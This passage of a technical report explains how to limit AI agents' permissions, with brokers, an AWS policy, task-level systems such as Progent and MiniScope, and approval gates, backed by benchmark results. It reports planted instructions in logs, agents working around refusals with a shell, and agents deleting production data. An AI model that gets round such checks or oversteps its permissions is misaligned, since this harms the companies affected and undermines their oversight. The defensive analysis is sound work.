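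The broker concentrates risk because it can reach the secrets for every service behind it, so an agent that took it over would gain all those credentials in one round of the reachability procedure. The broker therefore needs its own machine, and the agent must not be able to edit the broker's rules. If the broker fails, all agents that depend on it lose access, possibly during the outage they are supposed to repair, so engineers need an emergency login that doesn't go through the broker.

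A broker can also become a confused deputy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Suppose an intern who isn't allowed to see guests' records asks for one through an agent that is. If the broker checks only the agent's identity, the intern gets the record. The broker should check the identities of both the user and the agent, and allow only what both are permitted to do.

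If a broker hides the database password from the agent but accepts any SQL command, the agent can still delete everything the password permits. Parkinson and colleagues treat the servers that run an agent's tools as potentially hostile, because such a server can do anything its credentials allow. The broker's password should therefore permit no more than one the company would give the agent directly.

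### A policy for a log-diagnosis agent

The cottage company could give its diagnosis agent an AWS role with this policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["logs:FilterLogEvents", "logs:GetLogEvents"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/prod/bookings:*",
      "Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z"}}
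    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["logs:Unmask", "secretsmanager:*", "ssm:*", "iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Version` | The edition of AWS's policy language, not the date of this policy |
| `Statement` | The list of rules starts here |
| `Effect: Allow` | The first rule grants permission |
| `Action` | The agent can search the logs and read individual entries |
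| `Resource` | The permission covers only the production booking service's logs, in one region of one account |
| `Condition` | The permission ends on January 31, 2027 |
| `Effect: Deny` | The second rule refuses, whatever other rules allow |
| `Action` | The refusal covers the five items explained below |
| `Resource: *` | The refusal applies to every resource |

The first denied item, `logs:Unmask`, would let the agent see values that AWS had masked in the logs. The next two cover AWS's stores of secrets and settings, and `ssm:*` also covers a service that runs commands on servers. `iam:*` covers changes to permissions, and `sts:AssumeRole` would let the agent switch to another role.

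AWS denies any action unless a rule allows it, so the agent couldn't do these things even without the second rule. But the second rule would still block them if somebody later gave the role broader permissions, as happens to the "Reader" role in Microsoft's example.

The policy doesn't limit which log entries the agent sees, so the agent can read any guests' details in the booking service's logs. The end date applies to the permission but not to the agent's login, so the company should issue a new temporary credential for each job, lasting perhaps an hour.

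### The cottage company's map, before and after

In the earlier example, an agent that started with one repository key could reach all four of the cottage company's systems. Suppose the company replaces that key with two narrow credentials: a token that can only read the booking service's repository, and the AWS role above.

Giving the agent a narrow identity achieves very little on its own. The release script in the repository still contains the old cloud token, so the agent can follow the same chain of credentials to the backups. The denials in the new policy don't apply to that token, because it belongs to a different identity.

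The company therefore moves the cloud token to a secrets store that only the deployment pipeline can read. It also masks passwords in the logs and blocks connections from the agent's machine to the database and the backups.

| System | Original repository key | Narrow credentials, cloud token still in the script | Narrow credentials, cloud token moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read and change | Read | Read |
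| Cloud account | Servers, logs and settings | Servers, logs and settings | One service's logs |
| Production database | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Backups | Reached | Reached | Not reached |

Once the token is moved, the search ends after one round because the code and logs contain no other credentials. If masking misses a database password, the agent has the password but can't connect to the database from its own machine. It could still repeat the password in its report, where someone else might use it.

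Part of the improvement comes from giving the agent less to do. The original agent had to fix a failing test, and this one can only diagnose faults. If the company also lets it propose code changes, the pipeline must test them without access to the cloud token. Otherwise the agent could write code that uses the token during the test.

An agent with narrow permissions is refused more often and, as OpenAI's tests showed, may look for a way around the refusals, which makes stray credentials more dangerous. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain more access, so removing them is as important as writing the permissions policy.

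### How far practice falls short

Li, Li and colleagues (*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, 2025) searched the source code of 2,562 MCP servers from one public marketplace for four kinds of sensitive function.

| Kind of function | Example | Servers using it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sending a web request | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
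| File | Reading or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Loading outside code into memory | 25 | 1% |

Many of these servers need the functions they use. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network. The study counts what appears in the code, not the permissions users granted or the ones the tools required, so it can't show how many servers have too much access. Ma and colleagues' later comparison of database servers' setup instructions with their code is better evidence of excessive access.

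Li and colleagues are mainly concerned that little confines an MCP server to the functions it needs. A phone isolates each app and requires the user's permission for certain features, but an MCP server often runs directly on the user's computer with high privileges. In their example, a plugin for searching local documents could also steal the user's keys for logging in to other machines. A careful cloud policy for the agent wouldn't prevent this, because the plugin wouldn't be using the agent's cloud role.

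Choosing a popular server doesn't mean choosing one with modest access. Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that less popular servers use dangerous functions more aggressively. They report 1,837 calls to sensitive functions from servers with at most ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), far more than from any more popular group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers studied, so they appear to count servers, not calls. If so, the share of servers that use system functions rises with popularity, from 45% of those with at most ten stars to 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000, perhaps because popular servers do more.

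*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 4,095 servers that used at least one sensitive function, including about 1,410 that could run operating-system commands. According to the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026), access tends to grow because developers request permissions for new features but don't give any up when they retire old ones. The problem predates agents. A study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

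### What official and industry guidance recommends

Recent guidance includes most of the measures above. Microsoft asks companies to give each agent its own identity, limit its roles by resource, data and operation, restrict it to approved tools, and record the authority behind every action. It also asks that each service recheck permissions on every call instead of trusting the program that sent the request. Microsoft recommends reviewing an agent's permissions together, because roles that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination.

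Researchers, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 endorsed a somewhat stricter standard, in which permissions follow the agent's current task rather than its lasting identity, and any increase requires explicit authorization. Under their proposal, developers would build checks that run before a tool runs, companies that deploy agents would set limits for their own systems, and cloud providers would supply isolated environments for running agents. China's industry ministry goes further in one respect, recommending that agents never use administrator privileges. None of these recommendations is legally binding.

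NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre plans a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

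Companies don't need to wait for that guide. NIST says they can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens under existing standards. The US National Security Agency also recommends short-lived credentials and a distinct identity for each agent, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the website of the authorization company Permit.io.

### Narrow permissions and partial information

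An agent that can see less may also diagnose faults less well. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting it to least privilege. If the checkout agent had not looked up the missing orders in the production database, it might have concluded that somebody had deleted them. If it had then recommended restoring an old backup over the live database, and an engineer had agreed, the shop would have lost every order placed since the backup.

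Faults that spread across systems are especially hard to diagnose with access to only one of them. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began when a change to database permissions caused a file to grow too large, which crashed the software that handled web traffic. An agent that could read only that software's logs might have found the oversized file, but not why it had grown.

The usual solution is to give the agent broad read access and limited write access. In the earlier count, a single agent with full access to three domains had 900 paths from a read to a write. If the agent keeps all 30 read operations but has only one write operation, such as proposing a code change for review, 30 × 1 = 30 paths remain. The agent can still trace a fault through all three domains.

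This removes most of the ways the agent could destroy data, but it doesn't limit what the agent can see. An agent that reads the whole bookings table has every guest's details in its context, and may repeat them in a ticket or send them to an outsider. Counting paths to write operations misses this danger, because any write that outsiders can see may also disclose data. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent leaked private tokens by adding a message to a support ticket.

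Combining sources can also make ordinary data sensitive. The cottage company's calendar shows when each cottage is empty, its website lists the addresses, and its maintenance notes contain the codes for the key safes. Staff may see each of these for their work, but an agent that reads all three could list the empty cottages with their addresses and codes, which a burglar could use to get in. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user who requested it is authorized to see the result.

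Wide reading must also exclude credentials, since read access to the repository was enough to reach the cottage company's backups.

A company can get much of the benefit of broad read access by giving the agent that access only to less sensitive data. Release histories, error counts, settings with the secrets masked and descriptions of database tables would help explain many faults and needn't contain customers' records. A broker could answer specific questions about those records, such as whether an order exists.

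Like the fixed form for reporting faults from logs, this covers only questions somebody thought of in advance. For any other fault, an engineer with access to the records would have to continue the diagnosis.

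## Setting permissions for each task while the agent runs

Even a narrow identity needs permissions for every job the agent does under it. Suppose the cottage company's repair agent restarts a service on Monday, corrects a setting on Tuesday and adds a database column on Wednesday. It has the permissions for all three jobs every day, so a mistake during Monday's restart can damage the database. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically configure an agent once, with every tool its role might need.

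A company can instead set permissions for each task, or each step, and have a program outside the model check every call. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials, with limits that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data or risky operations. The difficulty is deciding which permissions each task needs, often before anyone knows how the agent will carry out the task.

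### Five ways to limit a call

| What the company limits | Example | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | A diagnosis agent has no tool for deleting servers | Deleting a server that only looked unused |
| Whether this step needs the tool | The restart tool appears only after a health check fails | Restarting a healthy service |
| The tool's arguments (the details of a call) | The restart tool accepts "staging" but not "production" | Restarting the live service by mistake |
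| The data the tool returns | An order lookup returns the order's status but not the customer's address | Leaking the address in a ticket |
| What a helper agent inherits | A helper that searches logs can't restart anything | A restart prompted by text planted in a log |

Many products offer only the limit in the first row. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools exist but don't, by default, authorize each call. An agent with a restart tool for staging can then use it on production unless its credential prevents this.

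*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes that a long-lived agent create a short-lived one for each task, with a filter between them that passes on only the information the task requires.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets the maximum permissions for a coding task before the model sees any text from the repository. The main agent proposes how much authority each helper agent should get, but can't exceed that maximum. Text planted in the repository might still lead the main agent to give a helper more authority than it needs.

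### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver checks the changes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between an agent and its tools. The check compares every call with a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the check blocks any call that no rule covers.

Suppose an engineer at the cottage company tells the agent to "restart the staging service", meaning the booking service. In a notation close to Progent's, the rule could be:

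```
allow restart_service
when { environment == "staging" and service == "bookings" }
```

| Environment in the call | Service in the call | Result | Is this what the engineer wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| staging | bookings | Allowed | Yes |
| production | bookings | Denied | Yes |
| staging | bookings-worker | Denied | No |

The third call is for a background program that sends booking confirmations. Suppose the program loses its connection when the booking service restarts, so it has to be restarted too. The engineer would have agreed to this but didn't think to mention it. Letting the agent restart anything in staging would fix the problem, but the agent could then interrupt a colleague's test of the payment service.

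When Progent denies a call, its default error message includes the reason and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments". That instruction is reasonable for an assistant that has picked the wrong email address, but riskier for a repair agent. Agents sometimes look for ways around a refusal, and one with a shell could still restart the program by typing a command. A company can instead set Progent to stop the agent or ask the user.

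Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them. The model sees the user's request and the list of tools but no outside text, so an outsider can't influence the first draft. The agent may need other permissions as it works, so after each tool call a model judges, without seeing the result, whether the rules might need to change. If so, the model reads the result and drafts new rules.

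An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P′*. The change is a narrowing if the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow, or *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change, including swapping one permission for another, counts as an expansion and needs approval. The set of calls the agent can make therefore cannot grow between approvals, whatever rules the model drafts.

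Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its assigned tasks with Progent as without it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most AgentDojo attacks even without Progent, which lowered the attacks' success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Current models resist injection better than either of these models, so Progent would probably have fewer attacks to stop.

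In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The result is therefore little evidence about the solver, and mainly shows that the model drafts good rules. The first draft alone, with no later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. The paper gives no figure for delay, though Progent calls a model at least one extra time after each tool call.

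A repair would probably need more approvals than an office task. In the checkout repair, every step after the first depended on an earlier finding. If the first draft allowed only reading the logs, the other four steps would each need an expansion. In the AgentDojo test, a standing rule allowed all read-only tools that weren't sensitive. If the shop had a similar rule and didn't consider its orders table sensitive, only the edit and the rebuild would need approval.

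### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary algorithm instead of a model to choose the permissions. It relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account at an online service without their password. Each service divides its operations into groups called scopes, such as "read calendar events", and a user grants a program some of them.

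1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. A scope's cost is based on the number of operations it permits.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks whether to allow them once, for the session or always, or to refuse.
4. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes. If the call is within them, the checker forwards it with the user's real credential, which the agent never holds.

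Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ over all scopes, while ensuring that the selected scopes cover every planned call. This takes some calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

The permission set with the lowest total weight isn't always the safest. Suppose a hosting company allows an agent to list its databases under either of two scopes. One permits 12 read-only operations, and the other permits listing, resizing and deleting databases. If every operation has the same weight, the solver picks the second scope because it permits only 3 operations. Zhu and colleagues allow other weightings, so a company could give deletion a high weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether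 the lowest-weight set is unique. If two sets have the same total weight, the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Scopes chosen by language models permitted up to 2.19 times as many operations on average as MiniScope's. For requests that involved several applications, MiniScope increased the running time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, while having GPT-5 choose the scopes increased it to 20.50 seconds. These times exclude the user's decisions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user.

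The solver also found excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations, including deleting email, although it advertised only reading and needed just 32.

MiniScope's evaluation doesn't include a rate of successful attacks. The design guarantees that no call goes beyond the scopes the user has granted. But if one scope covers both restarting and deleting a service, a user who approves a restart has also permitted deletion.

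### Hiding a dangerous tool until the task needs it

Progent and MiniScope block a call after the agent has chosen it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) instead proposes hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them, a method called risk-aware causal gating. Someone first specifies what must be true before the agent uses each tool, what the tool makes true, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. At each step, a program finds the most efficient sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the tools it needs next.

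The program scores each sequence by adding its number of steps to λ times its total risk, where λ is a penalty the company sets, and picks the sequence with the lowest score. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. With λ = 2, one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and four low-risk steps score 4, so the program takes the longer, safer route. With λ = 0.5, the high-risk step scores 3, so the program chooses that step instead.

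A risky tool on the chosen route stays hidden from the agent until a trusted source has recorded the required authorization. For a restart, this could be a failed health check from the monitoring system. A report in the logs that the service is down wouldn't count, because an outsider could have written it.

Iyer and Babu tested seven models on 80 tasks involving email, files and calendars, with three versions of a planted instruction in each. They compared their method with a simpler one that also shows the model only the next useful tool but ignores risk and authorization. The models made the attacker's risky call in 25% of trials with the simpler method and in none with the new one. With both methods, the models completed every task that required a risky action. The models processed about 17% more text with the new method.

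All seven models had the same results because of how Iyer and Babu built the test. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the simpler method showed the dangerous tool too early. The tool wasn't available under the new method, so how well a model resisted the instruction made no difference.

The rate went back up to 25% when planted text could forge the authorization. In a run with a scripted agent and λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed authorization failed because the program chose the short, risky route and then kept hiding the tool that the route required. Setting the penalty too low would therefore cause wrong denials as well as more risk.

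### Charging for permissions by the minute

Checking each call doesn't make an agent give back permissions it no longer needs, and *CreepScope* (2026) also separates the two problems. Parkinson and colleagues address unreturned permissions with "elastic least privilege", in which an agent borrows extra permissions and pays for them.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can borrow, and the company's security team sets a ceiling, the combinations of permissions it may never have. One such combination would give the agent all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two (processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the power to change systems or communicate externally). Each loan has a time limit and uses up part of a budget every minute. The budget refills gradually, and baseline permissions don't draw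 on it. If it runs out, the system that issues credentials withdraws everything borrowed. The model can see how quickly each permission uses the budget, so it can choose a way to do the task that uses less of it or return a permission early.

The price per minute depends on three things:

- **Power:** permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9.
- **Closeness to the ceiling:** the weights are multiplied by 1.5 if the session has one of the three forbidden properties and by 3 if it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.
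- **Repetition:** the price rises if the agent has made many recent requests.

In a worked example, an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and then has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six more. By then, repetition has raised the combined rate to 14 units a minute, so the repair uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

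Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which someone plants a comment instructing the agent to copy the user's private code and publish it. As the agent borrows access to one private repository after another, the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and its budget runs out after it has gained access to eight repositories. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish, even after it has lost access to the private code, because the agent has already read sensitive data in that session.

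Both examples use illustrative parameters and involve no real agent. Parkinson and colleagues say it isn't yet known whether models would respond to the prices. An attacker could also make an agent waste its budget, which might leave it unable to help during an outage.

A budget, like a time limit on a token, does little to prevent fast, permanent damage. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling exclude any action whose misuse can't be undone, or that a person approve each use. The limits also apply only to credentials that the system issued, so they don't cover an old token left in a file.

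### OpenKedge: checking the live system before a change

The systems described so far don't check how a change would affect the infrastructure in its current state. He and Yu (2026) argue in *OpenKedge* that "authorized actions are not necessarily safe actions". An agent may have permission to delete an unused server, for example, but be wrong that the server is unused.

1. The agent submits a proposal, such as shutting down a particular server. It can't send the command itself.
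2. OpenKedge uses AWS's records to find out what depends on the server and how much traffic is passing through it.
3. Fixed rules approve the proposal, reject it or refer it to a person.
4. If they approve it, OpenKedge creates a temporary AWS credential for that action on that server.
5. A log links the proposal to the evidence, the decision and the result.

The rules can also protect people's recent work. In one example, an agent with a trust score below 0.8 can't change a setting that a person changed in the past hour.

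He and Yu simulated two infrastructure accidents. In one, an agent proposed shutting down a server it believed was unused, and OpenKedge rejected the proposal because other services depended on the server. In the other, OpenKedge stopped an agent from reducing capacity at a busy time. These tests are closer to real repair work than the office benchmarks are, but they can't show how often OpenKedge would reject a sound repair or miss a dependency that isn't in AWS's records, such as a partner's program that connects once a month.

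A check like this could have prevented the loss at DataTalks.Club, because it would have shown that a production database was in use. It would probably not have helped at PocketOS, because OpenKedge can check only the requests that pass through it, and the agent there sent its request directly to the hosting company.

### The gap between permission and intent

A permission specifies what the agent may do, but following it doesn't guarantee the result the user wants. In the staging example, the rule stopped the agent from restarting a program the engineer would have wanted restarted. The same rule would let the agent restart the booking service 50 times in ten minutes, or restart it before anyone had saved the logs that explained the fault.

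*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) treats both too much and too little tool use as faults, which it calls excessive and insufficient agency. Measuring only blocked attacks does not detect insufficient agency.

More precise permissions reduce the gap between what an agent may do and what its task requires. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, compares a general permission to transfer money with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. Under their system, also called PAuth, giving the agent a task authorizes only the specific operations the task implies.

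One objection is that ordinary language is too ambiguous to produce exact permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), another account of PAuth, replies that similar arrangements already exist. An escrow company, for instance, holds a buyer's money and may release it only on the agreed terms. The comparison works well for payments, where the request names an amount and a recipient. It works less well for a request like "Find out why the checkout is failing and fix it", which doesn't name a file, a setting or a server.

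Some requests are vague even when the steps are simple. "Clean up staging" could mean deleting old logs, test databases or backups. If the permissions cover only the logs, the agent may not be able to finish, but if they cover all three, it may delete something the engineer needed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to grant more permissions than the task requires. Asking the engineer which items to delete would take a few seconds and often be the best solution.

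Harmful actions within the permitted scope are harder to prevent, and most of these systems don't try to prevent them. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only what the task requires. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo because even a person couldn't recognise the deception. In both, planted text persuades the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is authorized to use. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding limits on a tool's arguments, such as who may receive a message, but warn that asking users too many detailed questions could lead them to approve everything.

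The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs would be hard for any of these systems to handle, because a repair agent may need permission to change settings and install software anyway. A rule that allows only the database address to change would stop such an attack, but someone would have to know in advance that the database address was the problem.

### When a model writes the rules

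A false diagnosis can also mislead the model that drafts the permissions. If that model reads the same logs as the agent, it may conclude that the attacker's repair is necessary and propose a rule to allow it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern that planted text could cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them.

Progent's solver ensures that no update can add permissions without approval. Shi and colleagues also tested three kinds of attack on the updates, which succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks, even when every expansion was approved automatically. But the solver can determine only that a change adds permissions, not whether the task needs them. If the model and the person approving the change both believe a false diagnosis, the solver offers no further protection. It also doesn't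 protect against a first draft of the permissions that is already too broad.

A company can guard against both problems with fixed rules that override the model's. In Progent, these could forbid deleting anything in production, whatever the task. But they have to be few and general, because banning every action that is occasionally harmful would also prevent repairs.

People can also write the task's permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers listed the allowed actions and resources for each task beforehand, and the model couldn't add to them. This is practical for a routine job like restarting the staging service, where an engineer can add the background program to the list after the first wrong denial. No such list exists for a fault nobody has seen before.

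MiniScope uses a solver instead of a model to choose permissions, but the agent still writes the plan that the solver works from. If planted text leads the agent to include deleting an email in that plan, the solver will correctly calculate the smallest permission that allows the deletion. MiniScope then prompts the user, who has to notice that deleting email wasn't part of the task.

### From office tasks to infrastructure

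The measured results for Progent, MiniScope and risk-aware causal gating come mainly from email, calendar, banking and similar tasks, where each tool usually has one clear purpose, such as sending a message. Repair agents often have a shell, and a rule about `restart_service` has little effect if the agent can restart production with a shell command. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its MCP tools, but then it doesn't cover tools built into the agent, such as a coding agent's own shell. To control the shell, a company would have to connect Progent more closely to the agent or replace the shell with a set of specific tools, in which case some repairs will need a tool nobody has built.

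Attack success rates also don't measure how much damage the successful attacks do. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* points out that an attack counted as a success could have produced a badly drafted message or deleted a repository's files. A 1% success rate might lead to very little loss when an agent does office work, but to the loss of a database when it manages infrastructure.

Most of the accidents Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker, so tests with planted instructions don't cover the most common problem. Task-level permissions should help with some of these accidents. For example, permissions for fixing a credential in staging wouldn't normally include deleting a storage volume, so the PocketOS agent would have had to request that permission. But an agent that believes a deletion is the right repair can give a persuasive reason, and the tests of these systems don't measure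 how often an engineer would approve the request.

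## Approval and recovery for the actions that remain

Some repairs need dangerous permissions. An agent can't clear a full disk without deleting files, and after a database moves to a new server, somebody has to remove the old copy. A company can require approval before such an action and prepare a way to recover if it goes wrong. Both take effort, so the company must first decide which actions need them.

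### Sorting actions by how they can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale, with a suggested rule for each level:

- **No effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, which can act freely.
- **Restorable:** the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, so it acts and then tells someone.
- **Compensable:** a further step, such as a refund, makes up for the action at a known cost. The agent asks first or stays within an agreed budget.
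- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs another person, an outside company or open-ended effort. The agent asks every time.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can undo the action, so the agent never takes it on its own authority.

An action is restorable only if someone saved the full earlier state, the agent already has permission to put it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The scale doesn't measure recovery time separately, but a company should, because losing a booking system for two days is serious if it happens on a Saturday when guests are arriving.

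| Action | How to undo it | Likely time | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Nothing to restore | None | Nobody | Any disclosure of what the agent read |
| Editing configuration | Put back the old value | Minutes | The agent or an engineer | Effects of the wrong value while it applied |
| Changing a database | Cancel before the commit, or restore a backup after it | Seconds before, hours after | The program making the change, or whoever controls the backups | Changes since the last backup |
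| Rebuilding an environment | Recreate the servers and restore stored data | Minutes for servers, hours or days for data | The agent for servers, the backup's owner or hosting company for data | Data that no backup contains |

One tool can belong to several levels, because the same database connection can look up one booking or delete every booking. The company therefore has to sort actions by their effect and treat any it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Sorting also takes judgment. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft, and most of the others were more severe than the draft's.

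A sequence of actions is only as reversible as its least reversible step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a filter to refuse any call that can't be undone well enough. With these calls refused outright, agents' average scores in simulated customer-service work rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Sending such calls to a reviewer instead would let the necessary ones through.

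Recovery often fails. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report bad losses, so the unrecoverable share among all mistakes is probably lower.

### What makes an approval gate effective

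An approval gate works only if the reviewer can see what an action will do and can stop it by refusing. Most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much it helps to give approvers more information. They had 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it attached contained the raw invoices.

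| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

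The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

For a deletion at the cottage company, a useful approval request might read: "Delete the production volume bookings-old, which holds 41,000 bookings. It was last backed up at 2 a.m. today. Restoring it takes about three hours and requires the database administrator." These facts should come from the cloud provider and the backup system, because an agent that has confused production with staging will describe the wrong volume. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that approval requests show whether an action can be undone.

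The most reliable way to learn what some commands will do is to run them on a copy. A command that clears out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete source code in another, depending on the project's setup. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with the network off. The system gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. In a second test, where the harm came from a tool that the command ran, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

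This method can undo only what happens inside the copy. A request to a hosting company to delete a volume takes effect outside it, so the reviewer has to rely on a preview, such as a Terraform plan, or on a trial against a copy of the database.

A refusal also has to block every route to the action. Jarmak describes building a queue for actions that only a person could authorize, then finding in an audit that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing. A gate should treat a missing component, an error or an unanswered request as a refusal. If the agent changes the target after approval, the gate should require new approval. The company can test the gate by refusing a harmless trial action and checking that nothing happened.

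### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's auto mode

People who see many prompts stop reading them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

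Users who wanted fewer approval prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off the prompts and lose their protection. Anthropic's staff had seen agents delete shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and try to change the structure of a production database. Auto mode was meant as a compromise.

In auto mode, low-risk actions go ahead, and a separate model checks the rest against the user's request and a set of rules. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

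Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate in the second test could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The rates also reflect the choice to use two checks. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of those 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check nearly eliminated the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through.

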